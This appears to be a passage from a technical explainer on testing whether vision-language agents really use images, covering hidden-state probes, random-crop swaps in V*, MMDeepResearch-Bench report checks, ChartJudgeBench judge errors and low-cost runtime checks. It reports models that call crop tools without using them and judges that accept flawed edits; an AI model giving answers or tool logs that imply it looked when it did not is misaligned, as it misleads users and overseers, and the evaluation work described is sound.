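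To get labelled examples, the researchers first asked the model each question with and without the image. They labelled the response given with the image as suspect if both responses gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions). They labelled it as sound if, when it didn't have the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer.

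Suspect and sound responses might differ merely in topic. To reduce this problem, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rephrase each question four times, and kept questions for which some wordings produced suspect responses and others sound ones. These are the probes' accuracies after training on such pairs, where guessing would get 50%:

| Model and benchmark | Classifier using only the response's words | Probe on the run with the image | Probe on the difference between the two runs |
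|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The probe on the run with the image beat the word classifier by 1 to 13 percentage points, so the vectors contain a little extra information. The difference probe looks far better, but it may mostly detect refusals, because it uses vectors from the run without the image and the label depends on whether the model declined to answer in that run. Anyone who can use this probe can also read the model's response from that run.

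The larger weakness is that the label itself can be wrong. Suppose a model guesses without a chart that global temperatures are rising, then gives the same answer with the chart. The rule labels the second answer as suspect even if the model read the line carefully. The researchers call their rule a heuristic and their results correlational. They chose this rule over two others because the probes were more accurate with it, but that doesn't show that its labels are more often right.

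### What a logged crop proves

Many agents can zoom in on part of an image, and the log then shows which part they requested before answering. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested whether such crops affect the answer. They replaced every crop that a model requested with one of the same shape from a random part of the same image. These are the accuracies on V*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs:

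| Model | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% |

For the first three models, the content of the crops hardly mattered. The other three often detected that a crop was wrong and kept calling the tool for another. Mini-o3 reached its limit on tool calls in 85% of runs. Requiring an answer at the limit recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so these models probably used what the crops showed.

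In a finer test, the researchers measured the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most probable wrong answer. For DeepEyes, the crop it requested widened this gap by an average of 0.41, and a random crop widened it by 0.36, so most of the gain came from calling the tool at all. This test requires access to the model's token probabilities, whereas swapping the crops requires only control of the tool.

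Wang and colleagues describe a run as "calling without looking" if the model was already nearly certain before its first crop, or if no crop helped noticeably more than a random one. Depending on the model, 35 to 73% of runs on V* met this definition. The answer in such a run may still be grounded, because the model had the whole photograph from the start and may have found the answer there. A tester can't tell from the log alone whether the model took an unnecessary second look or guessed.

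In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge whether any of a model's crops contained the object in question. GPT-4o found the object in at least one crop for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's. This check can expose irrelevant crops, but a crop that contains the right object may still have had no effect on the answer.

A fluent description doesn't prove that a model saw an image, since models have described licence plates and newspaper headlines in images that did not exist. A model's report of its source can still be informative. Zhang and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 followed false page text, it never named the pixels as its source. But they could establish this only because they had planted the false text and knew which source the answer matched.

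### Checking a long report against written facts

*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests how faithfully models use images in long reports with citations. Each of its 140 tasks includes images such as charts, tables or screenshots. The person who prepared the task wrote down the main facts in those images, including names, numbers, axis labels and trends.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the finished report with these facts without seeing the images. It scores the report from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 6 passes. Under its instructions, the judge should fail any report that misidentifies something or describes something that isn't there, but tolerate missing details.

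GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate, 52%. Four text-only models passed 14 to 19% of tasks, although they received only references to the image files. A pass therefore does not prove that a model used the images. The model may have inferred the facts from the question, or said too little about the images to make a serious mistake.

The judge is also inconsistent. When it judged the same reports five times, two verdicts on the same report agreed 73% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. On another set of reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 39% of them and GPT-5.2 passed 26%.

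Huang and colleagues sort the failures into five categories:

| Category | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Entity misidentification | Names the wrong person, object or organisation |
| Reference or mapping drift | Attaches a statement to the wrong image |
| Detail or symbol extraction | Misreads a number, date, label or table cell |
| Logical or knowledge conflict | Contradicts the evidence or established facts |
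| Structural or task-level omission | Leaves out something the task requires |

Extraction errors are mostly perception errors, and mapping drift is a form of binding error. In one report about Japan, Qwen3-VL described a population table as the unemployment chart, the unemployment chart as the chart of assets and output, and the chart of assets and output as the population data.

None of the categories covers source errors. If a report gives the wrong number, the judge can't tell whether the model misread the chart or took the number from a web page. To find out, a tester would have to change the chart or the web page and run the task again.

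### Can another model judge the chart?

Developers also use vision-language models to judge charts directly. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested 26 models from 2024 and 2025 in this role. In the first task, the judge sees two versions of a chart, one with a planted flaw such as overlapping text, a cut-off axis or a missing line, and picks the better version. The researchers showed each of the 1,003 pairs in both orders and required the right choice both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

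Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0%, GPT-5.2 scored 79.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.6%. The 26 models averaged 35.3%. DeepSeek-VL chose the first image 99.9% of the time and scored 0.2%. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to plant the flaws, which may have given it an advantage, although five experts then removed unclear cases.

In the second task, the judge accepts or rejects a single chart that a model has edited or copied. Even the strongest judges made many mistakes:

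| Judge | Flawed edits accepted | Good edits rejected | Flawed copies accepted | Good copies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 5% | 42% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 9% | 16% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 12% | 44% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45% | 16% | 19% | 39% |

In one case, a user asked to move a chart's legend to the top left corner. The edited chart had the legend there, but it now covered a bar and some labels. Gemini 3 Pro accepted the edit because the legend had moved as requested.

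Four worked examples in the prompt raised the share of flawed edits that Gemini 3 Pro rejected from 64% to 84%. Wu and colleagues report only this rate for this experiment, so the judge may also have rejected more good edits. A majority vote over up to nine runs helped the strongest judges somewhat but did little for most open models. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but not those a judge makes in nearly every run.

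The same problem arises when the agent and its judge share a weakness. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 chart questions wrong. A judge that misses 30% of errors at random would pass three of the wrong answers. But if both models attach the nearest number to a line, as many models did on the contour plots, the judge makes the same mistakes and could pass all ten. It would also reject an agent that read those plots correctly. A judge from another company may not help, since models from several companies made that error.

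### Scoring against a known specification

A tester who made the chart doesn't need a visual judge to check answers about its values. A simple program can compare the agent's answer with the chart's specification, even when two bars are as hard to tell apart as those for Billing and Returns. ChartJudgeBench uses planted flaws in a similar way. The researchers knew which change they had requested in the code, so they could test the judges against it.

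Comparing one chart's code with another's is less reliable. Wu and colleagues point out that different programs can draw the same chart, while a small change in the code can ruin the chart. For example, if the code ends the axis at 90, it cuts off the top of a bar that should reach 100. For questions about layout, the tester has to draw the chart and measure where its elements ended up.

The judge in MMDeepResearch-Bench uses written facts instead of the image. It therefore can't misread the image, but it also can't check anything the task's author left out of those facts.

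### Checks in ordinary use

In ordinary use, the correct answer is usually unknown and nobody has planted a false one. The available checks mostly look for disagreement:

| Check | Extra cost per answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record when and where the agent got each value | Almost none | Which value the answer actually used |
| Query the current data again | One query, no model call | Faults that exist only on the screen |
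| Have a fresh copy of the model read a crop of the screen without the page text | One model call | Mistakes that both copies make |
| Ask again without the image | One model call | Whether the first answer used the image, if both answers match |
| Check that each logged crop contains the right object | One model call per crop | Crops that had no effect |

The crop can take little compute because a single tile uses far fewer visual tokens than a full screenshot. Checks before every action, such as the consistency gate, take more compute and can require several extra model queries per click on crowded screens.

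Checking a long report is even more expensive. The full evaluation in MMDeepResearch-Bench, which also covers citations and writing, took an average of 35 model calls and cost about $0.36 per report. Only one of those calls compared the report with facts about the images, and a person had to write those facts down beforehand. Nobody does that for an ordinary request.

A developer could run the crop check only on answers that lead to an action, or on pages where the text is older than the screenshot. On the ticket dashboard, the fresh copy would read 41 from the crop, but the agent answered 38. The application could then take a new snapshot of the page and ask the agent again before showing the user either number.
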